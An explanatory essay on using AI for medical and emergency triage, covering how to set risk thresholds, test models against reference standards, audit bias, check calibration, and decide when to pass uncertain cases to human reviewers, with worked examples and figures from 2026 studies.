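Clinicians know more about what a delay does to a patient, but weighing one harm against another is not a purely medical question. Doctors and patients tend to value harms differently, and Wynants and colleagues think the patients' values ultimately matter more. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes these values in the formula for treatment decisions, using a multiplier for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease.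 A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high.

Triage can't follow individual preferences like this, because much of the harm from a false alarm falls on other people. A caller who thinks she may be dying has good reason to want a threshold of zero for her own call, but the service has to choose for everyone who might call. The decision therefore belongs with whoever is publicly accountable for it. Clinicians should supply the facts about delay, and patients should help weigh the trade-off.

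The people setting the threshold can use a range instead of agreeing on a single number. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. If the answers run from 10 to 100, the threshold should lie between about 1% and 9%, and the service can check how the model performs across that range.

Managers have reasons to keep the figures private. After a death, "we accept one missed arrest to avoid 28 unneeded ambulances" would look terrible in a newspaper, and fear of such coverage could lead a service to set its threshold too low. A published ratio may also seem more exact than it is, as the unreliable Copenhagen figure shows. It would also be out of date whenever ambulances ran short.

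The case for publishing the ratio is stronger, because the threshold implies one anyway and secrecy only prevents patients and other services from questioning it. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment, and a national task force later recommended a higher one. Outsiders could follow this dispute between experts because both thresholds were public. Publication also helps after a death, when investigators need to know whether the system failed or worked as intended at the threshold the service had chosen. A service worried about false precision can publish a range and the rule for moving within it when ambulances run short.

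## Testing a triage model before it is used

A threshold protects patients only if the model's estimates are reliable, so a service has to establish that they are before anyone depends on them. The basic test is to run the model on cases whose right priority is already known and count its mistakes. This is difficult because clinicians often disagree about the right priority, and the cases that are easiest to collect are very different from real calls or real patients at the triage desk.

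### What counts as the right answer

Every test needs a reference standard, the set of answers it treats as correct. The easiest one to obtain is the level that the nurse or dispatcher recorded at the time, since almost every past case has one. But those levels include the staff's mistakes, so a model can score well by repeating them and is marked wrong whenever it avoids one.

In the invented example of a thousand callers, staff gave high priority to 135 people, 40 of whom had a true emergency, and missed 10 other emergencies. Suppose a perfect model flags the 50 true emergencies and nobody else. If the staff's decisions are the standard, the model's sensitivity appears to be only 30%, because it flags 40 of the 135 callers they gave high priority. The 10 emergencies that only the model caught count as overtriage.

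Staff errors also affect some groups of patients more than others. In the Kaiser data, nurses undertriaged Black men 41% more often than White women (Basu, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, 2026). A study of children with behavioural symptoms in 15 US emergency departments compared the triage levels nurses assigned with the care each child later received. Nurses chose the right level in 34.4% of visits, overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5% (HealthDay, *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms*, 2026). Undertriage was more likely for Black and Hispanic children (Lurie Children's, *ER Triage for Children's Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias*, 2026).

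Some of these gaps could come from differences in how patients presented. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by using a language model and records from Bordeaux University Hospital to compare each patient's triage with that of an otherwise identical patient of the other sex. When a female nurse had triaged a man, changing the patient to a woman tended to produce a less severe score, a difference of 1.6%. For male nurses, the difference was close to zero. No nurse saw the altered records, so the result depends on how well the model predicts what the nurse would have done.

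A model trained to copy nurses may learn such differences too, and a test against nurses' levels would reward it for them.

Labels drafted by an AI can also be wrong. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose labels for a test on messages that patients had sent to an online doctor service. They then reviewed the labels by hand and changed 114 of 300.

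The alternatives are later outcomes and panels of clinicians. Later outcomes, which the Kaiser study used, miss emergencies that nobody diagnosed, and clinicians on a panel disagree with each other. A reasonable compromise is to use outcomes for the most urgent cases and a panel for the rest, without showing the panel the model's answer or the nurse's. The service can then compare the model with its own staff against the same standard, and that comparison matters more than the model's score alone.

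### Counting the errors separately

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels assigned by nine freely available models with those assigned by nurses at a children's hospital. Each model received either the raw triage note or a short summary of it. Three of the results show why a single accuracy figure is not enough.

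| Model and input | Any disagreement | Undertriage | Overtriage | Significant undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw note | 59.4% | 6.0% | 53.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summary | 51.7% | 20.7% | 31.0% | 11.4% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B, summary | 82.9% | 1.7% | 81.1% | 1.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B had less total disagreement with the nurses when it used the summary, but its undertriage more than tripled, and the undertriage that the researchers class as significant doubled. MedLLaMA2-7B had the least undertriage of the three models because it rated four in five children as more urgent than the nurse had.

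The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B further on about 117,000 of the hospital's own cases. Its ratings were then closer to the nurses' than those of any other model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is encouraging because the model is small enough to run inside a hospital. However, the 353 test cases were unusually well documented. Only about 10,000 of roughly 117,600 visits had the core information the test required. The researchers also excluded behavioural cases and children who went straight to treatment, including most of those at level 1. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would handle the sickest children or incomplete records.

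### Triage as the conversation unfolds

A model that reads a finished triage record starts with most of the problem solved, because the nurse has already chosen what to ask, measured the pulse and written down what seemed important.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on conversations between a nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from real records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The models gave an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level at five checkpoints in each conversation. The first was after four turns, when the patient had just explained why she came, and the last was at the end.

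The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones.

1. Square the size of each error. Being one level off costs 1, two levels 4, and four levels 16.
2. Add up these costs.
3. Divide by the average cost of handing out the same answers to the patients at random.
4. Subtract the result from 1. Perfect agreement scores 1, and answers no better than chance score about 0.

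Suppose five patients have true levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 6. Assigning the same ratings at random would give 12 on average, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. This is usually described as moderate agreement, although the model got three of the five patients wrong and never used level 1. Kappa also doesn't account for the direction of an error. Rating a level 1 patient as level 3 carries the same penalty as rating a level 5 patient as level 3, though only the first mistake is likely to kill someone.

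Given the finished records, the models scored from 0.592 (GPT-5.5) to 0.701 (Claude Opus 4.6). Every model scored lower on the conversations, at every checkpoint, and receiving more of the conversation did not significantly improve the scores. In another comparison, on 50 of the generated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could each choose when to commit to a triage level. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215. The clinicians also tended to wait longer before deciding.

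The problem seems to be anchoring, in which an early impression outweighs later information. When Srirag and colleagues deleted the first four turns, the scores changed and stayed that way. When they moved those turns to the end, the scores recovered only at the end. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. Two of the models could list warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they seem able to find the information but not use it properly. A model like this might assign the 68-year-old woman a middle triage level when she mentions her cough, and keep it after the nurse reads out her pulse and breathing rate.

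The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, given how often nurses disagree with reference answers elsewhere. The generated conversations may have made the correct triage level unusually clear, which would make the models' results look worse because they failed on easy cases. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning for the main runs, but turning it on helped only the smallest Gemma model, and only slightly.

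Real callers also leave things out, and sometimes the right response is another question. For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues so that the patient's information arrives in up to three stages. At each stage the correct action is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 stages they had set aside, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that averages performance over the four actions. A model loses points for missing patients who need an action and for choosing that action for patients who don't.

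With no instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46.9–63.4, and 10 of the 11 models improved. But when the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so even with the instruction, and the models often recommended care straight away. That advice could be too urgent or not urgent enough, because the missing information might have ruled out an emergency or revealed one.

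The correct answers here are open to question. GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the models' replies. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the cases that raised doubts.

### The ChatGPT Health test and its critics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service within its chatbot, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team, based at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 patient descriptions and submitted each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

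ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies, the result that drew attention. This was 33 of 64 replies to four descriptions of only two conditions. Each condition appeared once with measurements such as blood tests and once without.

| Condition | With measurements | Without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 undertriaged | 15 of 16 undertriaged |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 undertriaged | 0 of 16 undertriaged |

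Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, usually from a lack of insulin. In all the examples the researchers quote, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The journal's peer reviewers objected that the test included too few emergencies, that no real patient writes like the test prompts, and that requiring a single-letter answer might change the result. In response, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 replies to these cases. Across the original and added emergencies, it undertriaged in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%. It also overtriaged in 64.8% of replies to the mildest cases, recommending a doctor when the patient could have stayed at home.

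Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models undertriaged in 17% of their replies to the four disputed emergency descriptions, and every undertriaged case was the asthma attack without measurements. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, and fell to 21% when they kept the rewritten version but required a single-letter answer.

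All the free-text "misses" were scored as C, advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the typical reply told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not check. Two AI judges had to give such replies a single letter and mostly chose C. A physician who reviewed a sample considered such replies safe, and also disagreed with the original team's view that the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately.

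Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients write less clearly than the descriptions used in their test, so the models are unlikely to perform better in use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can answer follow-up questions, which the original prompt forbade. Neither team tested real patients answering such questions. In an earlier version of their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite.

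The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The asthma failure still matters, because the version with measurements described low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which in an asthma attack can mean that breathing is about to fail. ChatGPT Health undertriaged that version in 13 of 16 replies. With the original prompt, the six newer models recommended the emergency department for it every time.

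Newer models still make such errors in psychiatric triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies even though the messages contained every fact needed for the right answer. They stated high confidence in all 23 cases.

### A model against physicians on real patients

The comparison with people most favourable to AI used real emergency patients. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 79 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses at triage, at the emergency doctor's assessment, and at admission. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told whether a physician or the model had written them, and in more than 80% of cases they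 said they could not tell.

At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases. According to epocrates' summary, the model scored 67.1% and the physicians 50.0% to 55.3%, a lead of nine cases over the better physician. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the model and the physicians had the least information.

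This is strong evidence that a model can interpret an emergency record at least as well as an experienced doctor, but it does not show that the model can set priorities. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey notes that the task was a second opinion on diagnosis, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point. Correctly diagnosing a broken wrist does little to order a queue, whereas suspecting sepsis can change a patient's place in it even if the suspicion proves wrong. On a separate set of teaching cases, an earlier version, o1-preview, did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than physicians did.

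The Boston result and the conversation study can both be right, because o1 read what staff had already written down, while the models in the conversation study had to revise their assessments as facts arrived. Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the form of the test matters. It gave an acceptable answer to 85.8% of the Mount Sinai descriptions under the original prompt, but its kappa on the unfolding conversations was only 0.215.

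The o1 model is now two years old, and developers have released stronger models than the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 used in the conversation study. Newer models may no longer show the anchoring, but a service can only find out by testing the version it intends to run.

### How many emergencies are enough

A perfect score means little if the test contained few emergencies. Zhou and Li's 300 patient messages included only 26 emergencies, even though the researchers had searched for urgent-sounding keywords to find more. A model that made no severe undertriage errors on those 26, such as telling someone with a stroke to rest at home, could still have a fairly high true error rate.

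1. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the model handles one emergency without such an error with probability 1 − p, and all 26 with probability (1 − p)²⁶.
2. Find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − p)²⁶ = 0.05.
3. Solving this gives p = 10.9%.

If a model badly underrates none of the 26 emergencies in a test, the test still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it badly underrates one in every nine or ten. A quick way to estimate this limit is the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an error, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. For 26 cases, that is 11.5%, close to the exact answer.

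A service needs about 300 emergencies without a severe error to bring the limit down to 1%. If it sampled calls at random and only one in 152 was a cardiac arrest, as in Copenhagen, it would need about 45,600 calls to find 300. It can reasonably collect extra emergencies to measure sensitivity, but it must then calculate the positive predictive value for the real mix of calls, or the alerts will look far more reliable than they are.

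The rule assumes that the cases are independent. The 128 correct replies to textbook emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test were for 16 variants of each of eight descriptions, and the variants mostly got the same answer. Treating all 128 as independent would give an upper limit of 2.3%, but counting each description once gives about 31%.

Automated tests can supply many cases cheaply. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) recommends using them early in development to find broad problems with undertriage, then using simulated conversations closer to deployment. It also recommends human evaluation as a further safeguard.

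### Changing only who the patient is

A model can perform well overall but poorly for one group, and checking each group separately takes more cases. To reach the same 1% limit for a group that makes up a tenth of emergencies, a service would need about 3,000 emergencies in all. A counterfactual bias audit avoids part of this difficulty. The tester runs the same case twice, changing only a detail such as the patient's race, and checks whether the priority changes. Each case serves as its own comparison, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct priority.

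*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 352 children's cases and ten open models, most from 2024 or 2025. The researchers recorded the ESI level each model gave each case, then added one line about the patient and ran the case again. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language and other non-clinical details. The researchers excluded one model because its answers to identical input were too erratic. The table shows results for five of the other models when the added line stated the patient's race or language.

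| Model | No change | Moved to less urgent | Moved to more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained on triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% |

Neither size nor medical training, which the two MedGemma models had, kept the models' answers from shifting. For the last model in the table, more than half of all answers moved by at least two levels.

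Much of this change, however, is probably a reaction to an extra line of text, which is a serious fault, rather than prejudice. Adding "White" to a case changed the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B's answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 19.0% for "Non-Hispanic Black". The gap between the two labels is a better measure of bias. Qwen lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases labelled Black and 8.8% of those labelled White, a difference of about six cases in 352. Language had a clearer effect. The model raised the urgency for 17.1% of children who needed an interpreter, compared with 4.8% of those described as English-speaking.

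Even the steadiest model lowered the urgency of 10.5% of cases when the added line mentioned a busy night or weekend. Colleagues sometimes urge nurses to do the same when a department is full.

The ChatGPT Health test also varied the patient's race and sex, and neither had a statistically significant effect. Among the clear cases that needed prompt care, the chatbot undertriaged Black patients in 19 of 112 replies and White patients in 16 of 112. The uncertainty range for Black patients' odds of undertriage runs from about half to more than seven times the odds for White patients, so the test could easily have missed a large bias.

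A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. For example, one that put every patient at level 3 would pass any counterfactual audit. These audits also miss bias in how the record was written, because they change the patient's race or sex and leave everything else alone. If a nurse writes "anxious" for one patient and "severe chest pain" for another with the same symptoms, the bias is already in the text, and swapping the label will not reveal it. To find it, a service has to compare undertriage rates between real groups of patients, using a reference standard that doesn't come from the same nurse's judgement.

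## Handling uncertainty and passing cases to a person

Testing shows how often a model is wrong, but not which calls it will get wrong. Some cases are unclear to any model because the caller is vague or the vital signs don't fit the complaint. If the software always has to give an answer, the dispatcher can't tell its guesses from its well-founded answers. A service can reduce this danger by giving the software another option when its answer is uncertain, such as passing the call to a person.

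### Four ways to respond

Suppose software at the triage desk can't tell whether a 68-year-old woman with a cough belongs at level 2 or level 3. It could ask another question, such as whether she has been confused since waking. This takes perhaps 15 seconds and is the best choice if the answer could change her level and she can safely wait. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) measured how much questions help, using 4,041 generated triage conversations based on real hospital records. After ten exchanges, a simple statistical model picked the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. When 11 language models asked the questions, they drew out about 53% of the available facts in the first six exchanges, but only 5 to 14 percentage points more in the next four.

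The software can also look for more information without troubling the patient. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis alarm in two San Diego emergency departments. When the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The alarm then sounds only if the notes support it. Over 754 visits, this raised the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

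Moving the woman up to level 2 doesn't delay her care, but it may delay other patients. This is the better choice when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm and help is available. The delays to others grow as a service moves more patients up. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency department records using different penalties for undertriage.

| Penalty for undertriage, relative to overtriage | Undertriage | Overtriage |
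|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 3 times | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 times | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the penalty for undertriage from equal to the penalty for overtriage to three times as large added about 0.7 points of overtriage for each point of undertriage it removed, and raising it from three to five times as large added about 2.1.

Deferring to a person takes a few minutes of review, plus however long the case waits for a reviewer. It makes sense when the patient can wait and the reviewer can find out something the software can't, such as how ill the patient looks. A reviewer who reads only the same text as the model may add little.

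The last option is to act provisionally and reassess. The hospital could put the woman at level 2 now and have a nurse check her in ten minutes, or an ambulance service could send a crew while a clinician continues the call. The patient loses no time, but a bed or an ambulance is tied up until the check is done. This works best when the first step is easy to reverse, like sending an ambulance, rather than hard to reverse, like sending a patient home.

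### Checking the stated risks

Passing uncertain cases to a person depends on the software recognising which cases are uncertain. The obvious signal is its own risk estimate, if that is calibrated. To check calibration, a service takes cases with known outcomes that the software was not trained on, groups them by estimated risk, and compares each group's estimated risk with the share that proved to be emergencies.

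| Stated risk | Calls | Emergencies | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 0 points |
| 10% | 150 | 24 | 16% | 6 points |
| 40% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 10 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of calls in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 percentage points. The 800 easy calls, which have no gap, keep this average low and hide a serious fault in the middle group, where emergencies are 60% more common than the model estimates. Decisions about deferral matter most for these middle calls. The gap in the last group is larger but could easily be chance, since that group has only 50 calls.

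A service should therefore look at the whole table and make separate tables for groups such as children or callers who need an interpreter. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) also found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that common aggregate measures can hide failures in models that hand over uncertain clinical cases.

### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule for deferral dates from 1970 and is named after C. K. Chow. Under this rule, the system defers when the expected loss from an error is higher than the loss from a review. The rule extends the alarm threshold described earlier, where M is the loss from a miss, F the loss from a false alarm and p the estimated risk, by adding R, the loss from a review.

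A review is worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than that of both staying silent and raising an alarm. If p is the probability that a case needs an alarm, and M, F and R are the losses from a missed case, a false alarm and a review, this requires p × M > R and (1 − p) × F > R. The system should therefore defer cases to a person when R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

A system that can pass cases to a person needs two risk thresholds instead of one. Suppose a miss does 28 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a review does half as much. The system should give no alert below a risk of 1.8%, alert at once above 50%, and defer everything in between to a reviewer. As reviews become more harmful, this range narrows around 3.4%, the single threshold the system would use without reviews. The range disappears when a review does about 0.97 times as much harm as a false alarm. Reviews do more harm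 when reviewers are busy, because patients wait longer, so the system should defer fewer cases on a busy night.

This version assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they miss one emergency in five. For a call with a 10% risk, the review now has an expected loss of 1.06, made up of 0.5 for the review itself and 0.1 × 0.2 × 28 = 0.56 for emergencies the reviewer misses. An immediate alarm has an expected loss of 0.9, so the system should skip the review and alert. Reviewer error is a realistic concern, because the nurses in the Kaiser study put about a third of patients who needed a critical intervention at level 3 or below. Passing a case to a person is safer only if the person does better than the software on the cases the software finds hard.

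### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of triage levels that contains the true one at a rate the service chooses. It works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it uses the model's past errors to decide how large the set must be. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The following example uses nine invented past patients and a target rate of 80%.

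1. For each past patient, take the probability the model gave to the true level and subtract it from 1. This error score is high when the model gave the true level a low probability.
2. Put the scores in order: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90.
3. Add 1 to the number of patients, multiply by the target rate and round up if necessary: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.75, is the cutoff.
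4. For a new patient, keep every level with an error score of 0.75 or less, meaning a probability of at least 25%.

Suppose the model gives the woman with the cough a 2% chance of being level 1, 35% of level 2, 48% of level 3, 12% of level 4 and 3% of level 5. Her set contains levels 2 and 3, so the system could pass her case to a person or place her at level 2, the more urgent of the two. If the model gives a man with a twisted ankle an 80% chance of being level 4, his set contains only that level, and the system can act on it.

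The method works because, when we rank a new patient's error score with the other nine, she is equally likely to take any of the ten places if she comes from the same population. She therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case her set includes her true level. But the 80% is an average over many possible calibration samples. With only nine patients, a service's actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 52% to 97%. A larger sample narrows that range.

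### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers all patients as a group, but not emergencies in particular. Of the thousand callers in the earlier example, 50 had a true emergency. A 90% guarantee allows 100 errors per thousand, so the system could get all 50 emergencies wrong and still meet it. Li and colleagues give the guaranteed rate among emergencies as 1 − α/π, where α is the permitted error rate and π is the share of emergencies. If emergencies are rarer than permitted errors, there is no guarantee for them.

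In a study of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years, the system at first sent every patient to human review. The researchers then adjusted the model's risk estimates to match the group's death rate, and the share sent to review fell to 42.5%. The overall rate of correct sets barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system now cleared, without human review, 39% of the patients who later died.

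One remedy is to calibrate separately on emergencies, which takes many more cases. A 10% error rate requires at least nine true emergencies, and a 1% rate requires 99. If one call in 152 is a cardiac arrest, as in Copenhagen, that means collecting about 1,370 calls for the 10% rate or 15,000 for the 1% rate. With fewer emergencies, the system has to include "emergency" in every set and can't clear anybody. In the lung cancer data, separate calibration cut the share of dying patients the system cleared to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of all patients to review.

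The guarantee also fails if the new patients differ from those in the calibration sample. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a system with a 90% target. The system achieved 90.4% on images from its original source but 84.2% on images from another. The share of cases it did not decide automatically also rose, from 67.6% to 88.5%, so reviewers would have had about 30% more cases to review. An earlier sepsis model, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, uses conformal prediction to detect unfamiliar patients and gives them no score.

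A guarantee can also hold but be of little practical use. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the prediction sets contained the true outcome at close to the target rate of 90%, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes. If the software acts only on cases where it gives a single answer, the errors may be concentrated in those cases. *Act or Defer*, a project from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, therefore calls for a separate limit on errors among the patients whom clinicians act on.

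### Language models' stated confidence

The evidence is against relying on the simpler approach of prompting a language model to rate its confidence and passing the case to a person when the rating is "low".

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* tested the chatbots in spring 2026 on 112 invented psychiatric cases, divided evenly among four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, a psychiatrist checked them, and 50 clinicians rated them independently. Each chatbot received one message per case, then chose a level and rated its confidence. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%. The 23 undertriaged emergencies mentioned earlier were 5.5% of the 415 in the test, and each time the chatbot advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In these cases, the chatbots often identified severe deterioration but treated the absence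 of suicidal intent or violence as reassuring.

Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. If a service had passed every case with a lower rating to a reviewer, reviewers would have received about 73 cases and none of the missed emergencies. The chatbots gave 786 wrong answers, so at least 700 of them must have been rated "high".

Nearly all the wrong answers (763) were overtriage, and deferral may not be the best remedy for those. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency fairly well, but their cutoffs were too low. When the researchers shifted each chatbot's cutoffs, accuracy improved with no loss of sensitivity to emergencies. They tested this on reworded messages about the same cases, so it may not work as well on new cases.

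In *ELICITED*, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 models completed triage conversations and asked for a score for each of the five Emergency Severity Index levels. They compared each model's confidence in its correct answers with its confidence in cases of severe undertriage, where it put a level 1 or 2 patient at level 4 or 5. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors, which suggests that stated confidence may become more useful in stronger models. But a lower average is not enough to justify a deferral rule, because a service would also need to know how many severe errors and how many correct answers fall below its chosen cutoff.

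Two substitutes also look weak. One is to ask the same model several times and defer if its answers differ, but the psychiatric chatbots gave almost the same answers when the researchers repeated the messages. The other is to consult a second model. In the conversation study by Srirag and colleagues, the six models agreed with each other more than with the correct triage level, so a second model would often have confirmed the first one's mistake. The models also didn't reliably identify when they needed more information. When they could choose when to decide, most assigned a level a quarter or half of the way through the conversation that followed the opening exchange.

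### Deferral that reduced errors

Qiang and colleagues got better results by also judging the quality of the record. Their model checks how many vital signs are missing, how clear the written complaint is, and whether the numbers and the text indicate the same triage level. It combines these checks with its own uncertainty into a confidence score and passes the cases with the lowest scores to a person. They tested it on two sets of emergency department records, one drawn from 418,100 visits.

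| Records | Undertriage with no deferral | Undertriage among the 80% it kept |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| MC-MED | 11.2% | 5.3% |

In the first set, the deferred fifth of cases must have contained about 60% of the undertriage errors, so the model was good at identifying cases it was likely to get wrong. This also worked better than deferring the cases where its top probability was lowest. However, the study used recorded triage levels, which have the flaws described earlier, as the correct answers, and it didn't test whether people would have handled the deferred patients better.

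Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, used conformal prediction in a model that predicts where patients will go after the emergency department, such as a ward or home. Without a "Don't know" option, the model's sensitivity on 56,000 test visits was 72%. At a 60% confidence setting, it returned "Don't know" in 4.9% of cases, and sensitivity in the rest was 74%. At 90% confidence, it returned "Don't know" in 34.5% of cases, and sensitivity in the rest was 88%. The improvement is partly automatic, because sensitivity is calculated without the hardest cases, which a person still has to decide.

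*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) directly limits how often the system makes the harmful error of silencing a genuine alarm. With the limit set at 5%, the system silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. The study also found that considering too many settings in search of the best ones can make it impossible to certify any of them, because the statistical correction gets stricter with each setting considered.

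### How many reviewers

Review work equals the number of calls multiplied by the share deferred and the minutes per review. A centre that receives 1,000 calls a day and defers 20% of them for a six-minute review has 200 reviews a day, which take 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. One reviewer on duty around the clock seems to be enough, with four hours to spare.

But calls arrive in clusters, and the reviewer can't use idle time from quiet periods to handle later calls. The table shows the average wait before a review starts, calculated with the standard queueing formula for calls that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length. The first and last rows use the deferral rates from the study by Abdulai and colleagues.

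| Share deferred | Review work per day | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 4.9 hours | 1.5 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 20% | 20 hours | 30 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 34.5% | 34.5 hours | Grows without limit | 6.4 minutes |

If the AI passes 20% of calls to a person, the service needs two reviewers on duty at all times, because with only one the average deferred caller waits half an hour. The service then pays for 48 hours of reviewer time a day to cover 20 hours of work, which can look wasteful to a manager.

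Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a constant call rate. If calls double in the evening, a single reviewer receives 100 minutes of work every hour. After three hours, about 20 cases are waiting, and the next caller to join the queue will wait about two hours. A service should therefore plan for its busiest hours and test what happens if the deferral rate suddenly rises.

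Even without AI, clinicians in English ambulance services review some Category 2 calls, the second most urgent kind, to check whether the patient needs an ambulance. According to a news report reposted by Patient Safety Learning, a pilot reduced ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. Three services reviewed about 40% of these calls while sending ambulances as normal. A fourth, West Midlands, held some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes to allow time for the review. Officials thought the reduction could be larger if services assigned more clinicians.

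### When nobody answers in time

Every deferral needs a time limit and a default action if nobody reviews the case in time. If the designers don't choose a default, the case usually stays in the queue, which for a patient with sepsis amounts to a low priority.

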